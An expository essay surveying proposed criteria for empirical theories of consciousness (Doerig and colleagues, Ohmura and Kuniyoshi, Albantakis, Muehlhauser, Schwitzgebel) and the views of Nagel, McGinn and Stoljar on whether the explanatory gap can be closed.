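Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, asked why there are so many very different theories of consciousness when other sciences have only a few. They suspected that nobody had said clearly enough how data should constrain a theory, so they drew up a checklist. They meant it to apply whatever one thinks about the hard problem. People fall asleep and wake up, and they see an image on one occasion and miss it on the next, and these changes need explaining on any view.

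Their first requirement is that a theory explain *paradigm cases*, in which someone is conscious under one condition and not under another. In a masking experiment, one arrow flashes on a screen and a second follows. If the gap is short enough, viewers report only the second arrow, yet they identify its direction faster when the first arrow points the same way. The brain therefore processes the first arrow whether or not the viewer sees it, so a theory has to explain what is different when they do.

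Many striking findings don't qualify as paradigm cases of consciousness. In the rubber hand illusion, people come to feel that a fake hand is their own, but they are conscious throughout. Doerig and colleagues compare this to watching someone hold up two fingers and then five, where the experience changes but the viewer stays conscious. A theory also has to explain more than one paradigm case. A six-neuron model can reproduce how perception alternates when each eye sees a different picture, but that makes it a theory of the alternation, not of consciousness.

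The other demands concern systems unlike a healthy human brain. A theory that ties consciousness to loops in the wiring has to answer the unfolding argument. A theory also has to settle whether tiny networks are conscious, because many proposed mechanisms need fewer than ten neurons. If supporters say that a tiny network with the proposed mechanism isn't conscious, their theory is missing something. Requiring a large network doesn't help, because a million neurons that all do the same thing behave like one. If supporters say that the tiny network is conscious, they need a rule for which other networks are, and no experiment can help them choose it. They also have to explain why a brain containing billions of small networks seems to have a single consciousness.

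Finally, a theory has to say which beings other than awake humans are conscious. Some theories tie consciousness to signals passing between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, which leaves open whether an animal without a thalamus could be conscious. Doerig and colleagues compare these theories to an account of Microsoft Word that describes how it runs on Windows. The description would be enough to run Word, but it wouldn't tell us what Word is, because Word also runs on a Mac.

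They judged thirteen theories and sorted them by the main difficulty each one faces:

| Main difficulty | Theories |
| --- | --- |
| No paradigm cases | One based on neurons firing in synchrony, and one based on quantum physics |
| Unfolding argument | Integrated information theory (IIT) and recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback in the brain |
| Tiny networks | Global workspace theory, higher-order thought theory and two others about the brain's computations |
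| Other beings | Attention schema theory (AST), two other cognitive theories, and two that tie consciousness to one circuit or one type of synapse |

Every theory faced at least one difficulty. Doerig and colleagues stressed that the scores were their own interpretation, and that a theory with difficulties might be repaired rather than dropped.

They also noticed that precise theories tend to face the problem of tiny networks or the unfolding argument, while vague theories avoid both but don't specify which other beings are conscious. AST avoids the problem of tiny networks because modelling one's own attention sounds complicated. If Graziano defined it as keeping a map of where the brain is processing most, a few neurons might do it. Doerig and colleagues write that asking whether such a small system is conscious is "nothing other than the hard problem of consciousness". So although the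 checklist was designed to set the hard problem aside, applying it to a precise theory raises the problem again.

### Is the checklist neutral?

The journal published many replies. In *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021), Fahrenfort and van Gaal objected that most of the criteria aren't neutral, because they depend on whether two systems do the same things, while theories like IIT are about mechanisms. An explanation of how a spring drives a watch still holds even though quartz watches keep time without one.

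That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that consciousness is a function. But Doerig and colleagues were worried about evidence. We can't find experience by opening a brain, the way we can find the spring by opening a watch, so we depend on what people do and say. A better version of the objection is that we also have evidence from our own case. In their *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021), Doerig and colleagues report that the most heated dispute was over whether first-person data contain information that no report can convey. They found general agreement only on the need for an unconscious alternative, as in the masking experiment.

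Del Pin and colleagues looked for a better method in research on working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind for a short time. Working memory researchers had surveyed their peers about which findings any theory should explain, and turned the answers into benchmarks. Del Pin and colleagues doubted that this would work for consciousness and suggested that the field instead agree on core features of experience, such as its qualitative character, its structure, its flow, and its being from a subject's perspective.

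Agreeing on features may be no easier. In *Ten Purportedly Essential Features of Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether ten features that people have taken to be universal really are. For example, experiences are supposed to be about something, but it is not obvious what a vague mood is about. Strong illusionists also deny that experiences have qualitative character, which is on Del Pin and colleagues' list.

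### Seven questions

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, propose seven questions that every theory should answer:

1. Phenomenal aspect: how can a physical or computational system have subjective experience?
2. Self: why is the subject who has the experience also the one who starts the action?
3. Causation: does consciousness have effects of its own?
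4. State: what explains differences such as that between waking and dreamless sleep?
5. Function: what mental work goes with consciousness?
6. Contents: what explains the variety and organisation of what we experience?
7. Universality: does the theory apply to different kinds of system, including artificial ones?

They wanted as few questions as possible and none that favoured a particular theory, so they left out the unfolding argument and tiny networks, which they think are problems only for people with certain theoretical commitments. They also did not take the distinction between conscious and unconscious processing for granted, because researchers define it differently depending on their theory. This was the only demand on which Doerig and colleagues had found general agreement.

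They treat the hard problem as a constraint. A theory must explain how experience arises, even if nobody can test that part directly, and must do so without assuming that everything has some experience. This requirement is less neutral than they intended, because illusionists think that nothing arises in the relevant sense, and Chalmers thinks the link between brain and experience is a basic law with no underlying mechanism.

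The question about the self also assumes that a theory of consciousness has to explain why the subject and the agent coincide. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi point out that doctors suspect a neurological disorder when the two do not coincide, which is good evidence that they normally do in people. But someone engrossed in a film has plenty of experience while doing almost nothing, so it is less clear that a theory has to explain this.

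### Building a small example

In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Larissa Albantakis, one of IIT's developers, recommends building *toy models*, which keep only a theory's essential features, to find out what the theory commits its supporters to. Physicists learned a lot about magnets from a toy model made of a grid of points that are each either "up" or "down" and respond only to their neighbours.

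Albantakis asks what a global workspace would look like if we built one. It could consist of two input units, with signals of strength 12 and 7, and a central unit that accepts only the stronger signal. The central unit feeds back on itself, so that a signal above 10 grows to full strength and a weaker one dies away. The signal of 12 grows, and the central unit then sends it back to both inputs. These three units have competition, ignition and broadcast. A supporter of global workspace theory who doesn't think the three units are conscious has to say what else a workspace needs, such as more processors, or processors that do something with what they receive.

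Albantakis grants that a toy model can't tell us whether the toy is conscious, since we can check theories only against the experience of people who can report it. But she thinks a toy model can show whether a theory is coherent and what it predicts. IIT's supporters have used networks of three to six units to improve their measures, and she says these models also made the theory specific enough for critics such as Aaronson to attack. IIT is bound to do well if theories are judged by their toy models, partly because its full calculations are feasible only for very small systems. The standard is still useful for other theories, because a theorist who can't build even a three-unit example probably hasn't yet said what the mechanism is.

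### Telling which and telling why

Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, distinguish *discriminative* theories, which identify which systems are conscious, from *explanatory* theories, which explain why or how they are. They count IIT as discriminative, and global workspace theory and AST as explanatory. Schurger and Graziano made a similar distinction but grouped global workspace theory with IIT, as a law that specifies only when experience occurs. So people can accept the distinction and still disagree about how to classify the leading theories.

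Li and Zhang argue that explanatory theories need discriminative ones, because no data can confirm a mechanism if we can't tell which systems are conscious. They are right, but a rough method may be enough to start with. Physicists began with crude thermometers and used what they learned about heat to improve them. Consciousness researchers also have a crude method, the reports of healthy adults, though nobody yet knows how to extend it to other beings.

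Li and Zhang base their own method on how we test whether someone knows a particular coin, which is to describe one side and ask about the other. They propose that if a machine had never learned anything about consciousness from outside, yet described its inner states as impossible to put into words or reduce to physics, we should conclude that it was conscious. Current language models couldn't take the test, because the text they learn from is full of such descriptions. But Graziano's AST is meant to explain, without appealing to experience, how a brain could come to make these claims. Someone who thinks that AST describes a possible machine, and that there is more to experience than the claims, has no reason to trust the test.

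Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, separate the hard problem from the *mapping problem* of finding which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. They think researchers can work on the mapping without settling what consciousness is, provided there is one. When they applied their method to current language models, the estimated probability that one is conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Much of the difference came from how much they trusted each kind of theory, and setting the hard problem aside let them state the disagreement more exactly but did not reduce it.

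### The robot test

Muehlhauser proposed a more practical test in 2017. If a theory were described to professional programmers and robot builders, could they, given several years, see roughly how to make a robot that works as the theory describes? Would we expect the robot to be conscious? And would it say that it was conscious *because* it was?

He developed the test from Graziano's complaint that an engineer who heard Crick and Koch's theory couldn't see how oscillations lead a person to say, "Hey, I have a conscious experience!" IIT has the same problem. Engineers could build something with a high phi, but the theory doesn't explain how phi would lead the machine to mention its experience.

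Muehlhauser also shows why it matters whether engineers could follow the description. Programmers can satisfy terms such as "goal", "pain signal" and "self-model" with simple code, even though the terms sound demanding. He imagines improving the hero of a simple puzzle game so that it plans its own route, has skin sensors that signal a "brain" when something hits it, pulls away from the blow, and keeps a running score of its health. The hero then arguably meets several of the criteria that Braithwaite used in 2010 to argue that fish are conscious. Muehlhauser doesn't think the hero is conscious and guesses that Braithwaite wouldn't either. If so, Braithwaite's terms must mean something more, and a theorist should be able to say what.

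The question about reports is the most contentious part of the test, and Muehlhauser openly assumes physicalism, functionalism and illusionism. If Chalmers's laws are true and experience has no effects, a robot could be conscious and say so, but its consciousness would not be what caused it to say so. Chalmers's theory would then fail the test despite being true. Chalmers himself is uneasy about the idea that experience plays no part in what we say about it, so this may be a fair objection to the theory. But it is an objection to a particular answer to the hard problem, and someone who gives that answer won't accept the test's requirement as neutral.

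### Three problems of evidence

Nearly all these authors want a theory that applies to beings unlike us. In *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness* (2025), Schwitzgebel argues that we are not close to a theory that covers every possible animal, alien and AI system.

We rely on introspection, which tells us reliably that we have a severe headache, but not whether we constantly experience things we aren't attending to, such as the pressure of a chair. Theories disagree about such cases. If we count only experiences that people can notice, we rule out in advance any theory on which some experiences can't be noticed. The problem affects even the masking experiment, where viewers say they didn't see the earlier arrow and experimenters conclude that they weren't conscious of it. A supporter of IIT could say that the viewers had an experience they couldn't report.

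The likely causes of consciousness occur together in us. For example, whatever enters a person's global workspace may nearly always be something they also represent themselves as perceiving. This makes it hard to tell whether global workspace theory or higher-order thought theory is right, and we can't take people apart to vary one factor at a time.

The last is that our evidence comes from a narrow range of beings. Striking a match in a kitchen is enough to light it, but only because the kitchen contains oxygen. Similarly, if we found that a workspace is enough for consciousness in humans, we would have shown this only for living animals with a metabolism, drives and an evolutionary history. We wouldn't know which of these is also needed, as oxygen is for the match.

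Schwitzgebel predicts that researchers will add theories faster than they can reject them. His argument doesn't show that a universal theory is impossible, or that it is wrong to want one. Newton extended his law of gravitation from the bodies he could study to all bodies, and astronomers could later check it against distant stars. But we would need to check a universal theory of consciousness on beings whose reports we don't know how to interpret.

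### Where the lists agree and conflict

| Requirement | Who asks for it | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A definite mechanism or rule | Doerig and colleagues, Albantakis, Muehlhauser | None of these authors objects |
| Coverage of many features of consciousness | The same, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi | None in principle, but they disagree about which features |
| Contrast with unconscious processing | Doerig and colleagues | The line between the two depends on one's theory |
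| An answer to the unfolding argument | Doerig and colleagues | It matters only if function is what counts |
| Application to other beings | Doerig and colleagues, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi | The evidence comes only from humans |
| An account of why we report experience | Muehlhauser | It rules out experience without effects |
| An account of how experience arises | Ohmura and Kuniyoshi | Illusionists deny that it does |

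The undisputed requirements are ones we would make of any scientific theory. People disagree about the requirements specific to consciousness, and which of these they accept depends largely on their position on the hard problem. Ruan (2023), in *The fundamental challenge of a future theory of consciousness*, proposes a single, more fundamental criterion, that a theory's model be necessary and sufficient for consciousness. But experimenters can compare the model only with measurements, and must then argue that the measurements match the experience. Ruan admits that the criterion is, in a sense, an empirical version of the hard problem.

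None of these lists includes Levine's requirement that a theory make the link between brain and experience intelligible. Leaving it out may be wise, because consciousness might still seem mysterious even after we have a scientific theory of it, as Mckilliam (2025) points out in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*. If so, puzzlement would be a poor reason to reject the theory.

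Doerig and colleagues give a reason to expect any present list to be incomplete. Thales knew that some stones attract iron, and he thought those stones had souls. He could have listed the attraction as something to explain, but he had no way of knowing that the explanation would also have to cover electric currents, which nobody had yet studied.

### Would Lamarck and Darwin have passed?

Naturalists in 1859 could have drawn up a similar list for theories of how living things become adapted to their surroundings. They might have asked that a theory describe a definite process, explain informative contrasts, apply to all living things, and give instructions that someone could follow.

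Lamarck's theory does well on contrasts, since it explains why cave animals lose their eyes but keep their ears. Anyone could follow its instructions by making animals use one part of the body heavily for generations. It does less well on scope, because plants have no habits and he needed a separate explanation for them. Darwin's theory explains the same contrasts and covers plants, and pigeon breeders were already following something like its instructions, so it would have scored a little higher. But neither man could correctly explain how parents pass traits to their young, and a strict examiner could have failed both theories for that. If the naturalists had also required a theory to say that an animal's needs direct how it varies, only Lamarck's would have passed.

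Darwin's theory has an equivalent of the tiny network. Selection should work on anything that gets copied with variations, including a chain letter. People make small changes when they copy one out, and the versions that frighten more readers into copying them spread, so the letter becomes adapted to its readers though it isn't alive. This isn't a problem for Darwin's theory, because anyone can compare the early letters with the later ones and see whether they became more frightening. But nobody knows what to compare to find out whether a network of three units with a workspace has an experience.

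## Nagel and McGinn: is the right form beyond our present concepts?

Researchers could start work now on most of the requirements in the published lists, such as a definite mechanism or a rule that covers animals and machines. Thomas Nagel thinks a theory of consciousness also needs a concept that nobody has yet. In 1974 he had said only that we have no conception of how a mental state could be physical. By 1998 he had stated some conditions that the missing concept would have to meet. Colin McGinn agrees that we lack the concept but argues that human minds can never form it. Daniel Stoljar thinks we may just be missing some facts.

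### A link that must hold but looks accidental

In his lecture *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (1998), Nagel combines two beliefs that seem to conflict. He thinks that no description of what a system does, however full, entails by itself that the system has experience, but also that the link between brain states and experience is necessary. He therefore thinks zombies are impossible, although their description contains no hidden contradiction.

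Suppose Nagel tastes his cigar when, and only when, his brain is in a certain state. If the taste and the state are one thing, then by Kripke's argument neither can occur without the other, and Nagel thinks we need to understand why. Chemistry gives us this kind of understanding of fire, since it explains why a fire in a small airtight space must soon go out. No account of the brain explains in the same way why a cigar must taste as it does.

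In *The Psychophysical Nexus* (2002), a longer version of the argument, Nagel explains that he isn't asking for a strict deduction. Physics allows a tiny chance that H₂O is solid at room temperature. It is enough that physics makes the familiar properties of water all but certain and leaves nothing else to explain. We can follow this explanation because a body of water is made of molecules, and its liquidity consists in how they move past one another. Nagel thinks this relation between whole and parts won't help explain experience.

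Nagel explains why the link between mind and body could look accidental without being so. We imagine bodies from outside, as things we might see, and minds from inside, by putting ourselves into a state like the one we are imagining. To imagine a zombie, we picture a working body and suppose that it has no experiences. Nothing in the picture prevents this, but the two ways of imagining are so different that we would notice no obstacle even if the link were necessary.

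Nagel also argues that imagining a taste without its brain state isn't evidence about whether the two are necessarily linked. To imagine the taste, someone has to put their own brain into a state like the one that occurs when they really taste it. If the link is necessary, they haven't imagined the taste without the brain state, because a state of that kind was in their own head, unnoticed. The exercise would feel the same whether the link was necessary or accidental.

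Doggett and Stoljar, in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, criticise an earlier version of this explanation, which Nagel had put in a footnote in 1974. They object that if we can't trust ourselves when we combine the two kinds of imagining, we have to give up too much. For example, we can imagine an actor who behaves exactly as if in pain but feels none, and most philosophers think this refutes the view that pain is just behaviour. Nagel's 1998 lecture contains an answer. If the view is that "pain" *means* certain behaviour, we can refute it by describing the actor without contradiction, whether or not such an actor is really possible. Nagel still relies on thought experiments to refute claims of this kind about meaning.

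Doggett and Stoljar's other main objection is harder to answer. We can imagine being blind without picturing darkness, by leaving sight out. Perhaps we can imagine a zombie in the same way, by picturing the body and leaving experience out. We would then not be calling up a taste, so the point about the imaginer's own brain wouldn't apply. Nagel's explanation therefore works better for imagining a taste without its brain state than for imagining a brain state without its taste. In both cases, it gives us a reason not to trust the link's seeming accidental, but it doesn't show that the link is necessary.

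### Sound before anyone knew about waves

Someone might object that it makes no sense to say an experience has a physical nature. Nagel replies that concepts differ in how much room they leave for discoveries. The ordinary concept of blood leaves room for scientists to find out what blood is made of. The concept of a number rules some things out, so we know without research that the number 379 doesn't have parents. He thinks the concept of a mental event neither clearly allows for a physical nature nor clearly excludes one.

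The concept of sound was once in a similar position. Before people knew that sounds are waves, they knew that sounds have loudness, pitch, duration and a rough location, and that several people can hear the same one. But if someone had said, without offering a theory, that a sound has microscopic physical parts, nobody would have known what that meant. The concept left open whether sounds had such parts, though people could easily have concluded that it ruled them out.

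People also knew what causes sounds and what blocks them, so investigators could look for something physical with the same causes and effects. Waves in the air turned out to have them, and the waves' physical features also accounted for differences in loudness and pitch. Experiences have causes and effects too, so researchers might look for the physical processes that share them.

Nagel says the likeness ends here. Identifying sounds with waves didn't require anyone to say that the waves have a felt quality, because the way a trumpet sounds to a listener belongs to the hearing, not to the sound. With pain, we can't set the feeling aside. If pain is a brain process, a single thing must have both the feeling and the physical properties, and we don't understand how it could. Nagel thinks the argument from causes might lead us to believe that pain is a brain process, but that we shouldn't believe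 this until we understand it. That is stricter than his 1974 view, which allowed that we can have good evidence for a claim we don't understand, as with the caterpillar in the safe.

The history of sound shows that a hypothesis can lack a clear meaning at one time and turn out to be true later. This is a reason for patience, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis about experience will also turn out to be true.

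### A third concept

Nagel doesn't think we can explain the link by working on our concept of experience alone or on our concept of the brain alone. He wants a third concept that entails both, so that we could see through it why they go together. He doesn't claim to have one, but he says a good deal about what it would have to be like:

1. It would apply to the experiences we already talk about and keep what is essential to them, including their subjectivity.
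2. Every description in its terms would imply both an experience and a physical process. Joining a mental description to a physical one with "and" would not be enough.
3. It would belong to a theory with real laws that explained the known facts about both experience and the brain.
4. Theorists would work out its nature from what it had to explain, as physicists did with the electromagnetic field.

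He hopes that if someone devised such a concept, people might one day observe a working brain and say, with understanding, "That's what the experience of tasting chocolate looks like from the outside."

Chalmers's psychophysical laws would not meet the second condition, because they start with two kinds of fact and connect them. His speculation that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect comes closer. But Nagel would want to see why anything with one aspect must have the other, and Chalmers doesn't explain that.

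Nagel conjectures that how pain feels, what it does and what happens in the body are all essential to it. The feeling and the bodily process each guarantee the other, and both guarantee what pain does. But what pain does guarantees neither of them, so a state with the same effects in a very different kind of body might not be pain. He also thinks a being with electronic circuits instead of a brain almost certainly could not have an inner life just like ours, which conflicts with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. Nagel offers little argument for this claim, but it suggests that his view, though vague, already rules out some theories.

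### McGinn's argument that we can't find the answer

A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't reach it. Monkeys presumably can't grasp what an electron is, but electrons exist all the same. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argues that we are in this position with the property that explains consciousness. His argument has five steps:

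1. Some natural property of the brain explains why it gives rise to experience. McGinn calls this property P. He finds it implausible that brains and experiences go together as a brute fact, just as nobody accepts that life simply appeared.
2. Introspection can't reveal P. It shows us the taste of coffee but nothing about how the taste depends on the brain.
3. Perception can't reveal P. Our senses present things in space, with properties such as shape and position. McGinn invites readers to think of anything they could see in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail.
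4. We can't infer P from what we perceive. People got the concept of a molecule by thinking of something like the objects they could see, only much smaller. Observations of the brain are physical facts, and we need only other physical facts to explain them, so nothing would ever lead us to P.
5. So P is closed to us.

He has a separate argument about bats. A complete theory would explain how a bat's brain gives rise to the bat's experience of echolocation. To understand the explanation, we would have to grasp that experience, and we can't, because our concepts of experience depend on the experiences we have. If the argument works, we can't have a theory for every creature, but we might still have one for human beings.

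### A mystery for us, not a miracle in nature

McGinn thinks his conclusion should reassure us. If P exists, experience arises from the brain without magic, even though the process can seem magical to us. A mind that grasped P would find it as unremarkable as the liver's production of bile. He therefore distinguishes a mystery, which depends on who is trying to understand, from a miracle, which would be a fact about the world.

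He illustrates this with an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume thought all human minds do. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature. We can derive this connection in a few lines of algebra by treating the gas as molecules, but this mind could never form the idea of a molecule. It would never find out why pressure rises with temperature, and might wonder whether the connection was an accident.

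McGinn also argues that consciousness is probably a fairly simple product of nature. Pain and vision appeared early in evolution and are widespread among animals, while language came late and only humans have it. Yet we have made more progress in understanding language. He made this argument in blog posts in 2025. Kuhn's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)* quotes them at length in a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026. In *Problems of Consciousness*, a 2026 post, McGinn calls our difficulty "a bug in the human cognitive system" and compares it to back pain.

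The evolutionary argument depends on our knowing roughly which animals are conscious, which is one thing researchers want a theory to establish. McGinn's first step is also disputable. If Chalmers is right that basic laws link brains and experience, there is no hidden property for us to miss. Like Levine, McGinn expects anything that arises in complicated systems to have an explanation, but he doesn't prove that experience does.

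Fodor, reviewing McGinn's book for the London Review of Books, agreed that the problem is real and not a confusion about words, but he wasn't comforted by an explanation that nobody can have. He wrote that the only substantive notion of explanation we have is explanation *for us*. He asked how an explanation that only God can understand differs from no explanation at all, and remarked that miracles would look fine to God too.

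McGinn replied in a letter to the paper that he agreed consciousness couldn't be a miracle. He argued that people who can find no explanation feel driven to believe in a miracle, and that closure gives them an alternative. He added that he was a materialist only in the mildest sense, because the property would belong to a science "radically discontinuous" with any we have.

Fodor's question has a good answer if some other mind could understand the explanation. Armadillos can't do arithmetic, but we can check that 7 + 5 is 12. McGinn calls a problem *relatively* closed if some minds can't solve it but others could, and *absolutely* closed if no possible mind could. He can just about conceive of a mind that thinks about brains and experiences as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. Such a mind might find the problem of consciousness easy. But he wouldn't be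 surprised if the problem were absolutely closed, and then it is much harder to say what he means by an explanation.

### Could we form the concept after all?

Physicists have formed concepts that are far from anything people perceive, such as curved spacetime. McGinn grants this but replies that they introduced those concepts to explain physical observations, so the concepts remained physical. Curved spacetime, for example, explains how things move.

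The reply considers the brain and introspection separately. McGinn concludes that we couldn't reach P by empirical studies of the brain *alone*, but researchers also study the two together, for instance by recording people's brain activity while they describe what they see. Studying two things together can require a concept that studying either one separately would not. Someone who had studied only magnets, or only electric charges, would have had no reason to think that one kind of field lay behind both. Physicists had a reason once they saw an electric current move a compass needle.

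Magnets and charges are both physical, so the example doesn't show that the same method would work for brains and experiences. But Nagel's third concept would take this route, and McGinn gives little reason to think it is blocked. McGinn argues that we can't bridge the gap by applying mental concepts to the brain or physical concepts to experience. Nagel agrees, which is why he asks for a new kind of concept. To rule that out, McGinn would have to show that every new concept extends an old one of the same kind, and his main example is the molecule. Kant and Driesch also inferred limits from what they thought explanations had to be like, and both put the limits in the wrong place.

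In *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure*, Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue that being unable to picture an answer is different from being unable to represent it. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, for example, but a student can work out that it has 16 corners. When McGinn asks readers to think of something in the brain that would remove the mystery, he learns only which answers they can imagine finding satisfying. They might be able to state the right theory and still feel baffled.

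McGinn anticipated a version of this. We know brains through perception and experiences through introspection, so the link might still seem mysterious even if we had the right explanation. He answered that if God handed us P, we would see how it solved the problem, since we can generally understand how two things are connected without knowing both through the same faculty. That may be so, but nobody can test it. If he is wrong, our puzzlement is not a sign of closure, and someone may already have the answer. Papineau believes the answer is that experiences are brain states.

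Another worry is whether we can understand a question if every possible answer is beyond our understanding. People understand "What is the capital of Peru?" partly because they know the answer will be the name of a city. McGinn replies that a mind whose concepts were all copied from its perceptions could still wonder why hot gas exerts more pressure, and that children often understand a problem before they could understand its solution. This seems right. Such a mind could think of the answer as "whatever it is about the gas that raises the pressure", and we can think of P as whatever it is about the brain that explains experience. But then we know nothing else about P. As an explanation, this would be no better than "the magician makes it happen that way", though McGinn doesn't offer it as one.

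Philosophers still dispute whether closure is possible. Uriah Kriegel argued against McGinn's thesis in 2003, and Demircioglu replied in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) that Kriegel's arguments are unconvincing. In *Mysterian News* (2026), McGinn wrote that he had expected readers to think him eccentric at first but to treat his thesis as mainstream within five years, and that he had been right.

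### Slugs on a mosaic

Stoljar, in *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*, is less sure that such views have caught on. He describes even the broad family that includes his own view and McGinn's as a minority position. He holds that we don't know some type of physical fact that is relevant to consciousness, but makes no claim about whether we could find it out. To say that we are closed to something, he argues, we would have to know the limits of human knowledge and that the thing lies beyond them, and we know neither.

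His best-known illustration, retold in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2006 book, *Ignorance and Imagination*, concerns intelligent slugs that live on a mosaic. The mosaic has two kinds of tile, triangles and pie-shaped slices, and some of the slices fit together to form circles. The slugs can detect triangles and circles but not single slices. Some of them reason that circles can't be basic and must depend on other shapes. But the only other shapes they know are triangles, and no arrangement of triangles makes a circle, so the slugs have good reasons for two contradictory claims.

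Suppose that one of the slugs imagines a mosaic with all the same tiles as theirs but no circles, which is the slugs' version of a zombie. If "all the same tiles" means all the triangles, such a mosaic is possible, but this shows only that circles don't depend on triangles. If it means every tile, including the slices, the slug hasn't really imagined such a mosaic, because slices in those positions make circles.

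Stoljar says the same about the zombie argument. "All the physical facts" either includes the relevant facts that we don't know or leaves them out. If it includes them, we haven't really conceived of a zombie. If it leaves them out, the argument shows only that experience doesn't follow from *some* physical facts. Either way, the argument doesn't show that experience is basic.

He told Richard Marshall, in the interview *epistemic consciousness*, that he had three reasons to think we are in this position: we should never assume that we know everything, our ignorance would explain a lot about our situation, and others have been in it before. Broad lacked the quantum theory of the chemical bond, and Descartes argued that nothing purely physical could use language intelligently at a time when nobody had the modern idea of computation, but in both cases the ignorance was temporary.

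Stoljar acknowledges that "we don't know" may not sound like a contribution, and imagines a man called Bill who steps up to a podium to announce his theory and says that he has none. Stoljar replies that his view is meant to address whether arguments like the one about zombies show that nothing physical could explain consciousness. He argues that they don't, without claiming to say what explains it.

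The philosopher David Lewis gave a reason to doubt that we are missing anything relevant: the brain is ordinary matter under mild conditions, and physicists understand such matter very well. Stoljar replies that we understand how the brain's mass depends on the masses of its parts, but not how consciousness depends on the brain. That is true, but it doesn't follow that we are missing a *physical* fact. Chalmers would say that we lack a law linking the physical facts with experience. Papineau would say that we lack only the willingness to accept that conscious states are identical to physical states.

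The Notre Dame reviewer asks how any further physical facts could make zombies inconceivable. People can know physical facts without having had any particular experience, but someone who has never seen red doesn't fully understand what it is like to see it. Stoljar accepts this difference but argues that a person with both physical and experiential concepts might still see a necessary connection between them. For example, anyone who understands both numbers and pain can see that if John is a number, he isn't in pain. The reviewer finds this unhelpful because it shows how a fact can rule out pain but not how a physical fact could guarantee it.

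The reviewer also notices a drawback of Stoljar's more moderate view. McGinn's missing property is unlike anything we know, so we can at least suppose that it would make everything clear. Stoljar's missing facts may be as ordinary as those that Broad lacked, and the more ordinary they are, the harder it is to see why they would explain consciousness when all the facts we already have don't. The slugs' problem is easier in this respect, because we can see how slices make a circle.

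### What could show them wrong

McGinn's thesis would be false if one human being found and understood an explanation of how the brain gives rise to experience. Stoljar mentions that the psychologist Steven Pinker bet on McGinn's theory but admitted that a Darwin or Einstein of consciousness could demolish it. Stoljar finds this hard to interpret, since the theory implies that no such human being can ever exist. But Pinker could consistently bet on the theory and still recognize what would refute it.

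People might not agree that someone had explained consciousness. If Dehaene and Naccache announced that the workspace explained it completely, McGinn could answer that they had changed the subject. Kuhn quotes a 2026 post in which McGinn says this of all the standard theories, from dualism to functionalism, because in his view they replace the mind with something else. The clearest refutation of McGinn would therefore be an explanation that satisfied people who now find consciousness puzzling. Continued failure to find one supports him only weakly, since hard problems that we can solve may also take a long time.

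McGinn's fourth step is easier to test. He would be wrong about how we form concepts if researchers trying to explain brain recordings and reports together arrived at a concept that was neither purely physical nor purely mental. Such a concept would be enough even if it explained only why one pattern of activity goes with a salty taste and another with a sweet one.

An explanation of consciousness in present terms would also refute Nagel's claim that our present concepts can't close the gap. But his hope for a third concept can't be refuted in practice, because he can always say that nobody has thought of it yet. A zombie would show that the link isn't necessary, but nobody could recognise one. Nor could anyone recognise an electronic being with an inner life just like ours, which would refute his belief that no such being is possible.

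Stoljar's claim would gain strong support if scientists discovered a new type of physical fact and zombies then stopped seeming possible, much as the slugs' problem would disappear if they detected the slices. To refute it, we would need to know all the relevant physical facts and find that zombies seemed just as possible. But nobody can tell when we know all those facts, and Closer To Truth's *Stoljar's Epistemic View and Non-Standard Physicalism* reports his conjecture that the physical world has properties that the instruments of the physical sciences can't measure.
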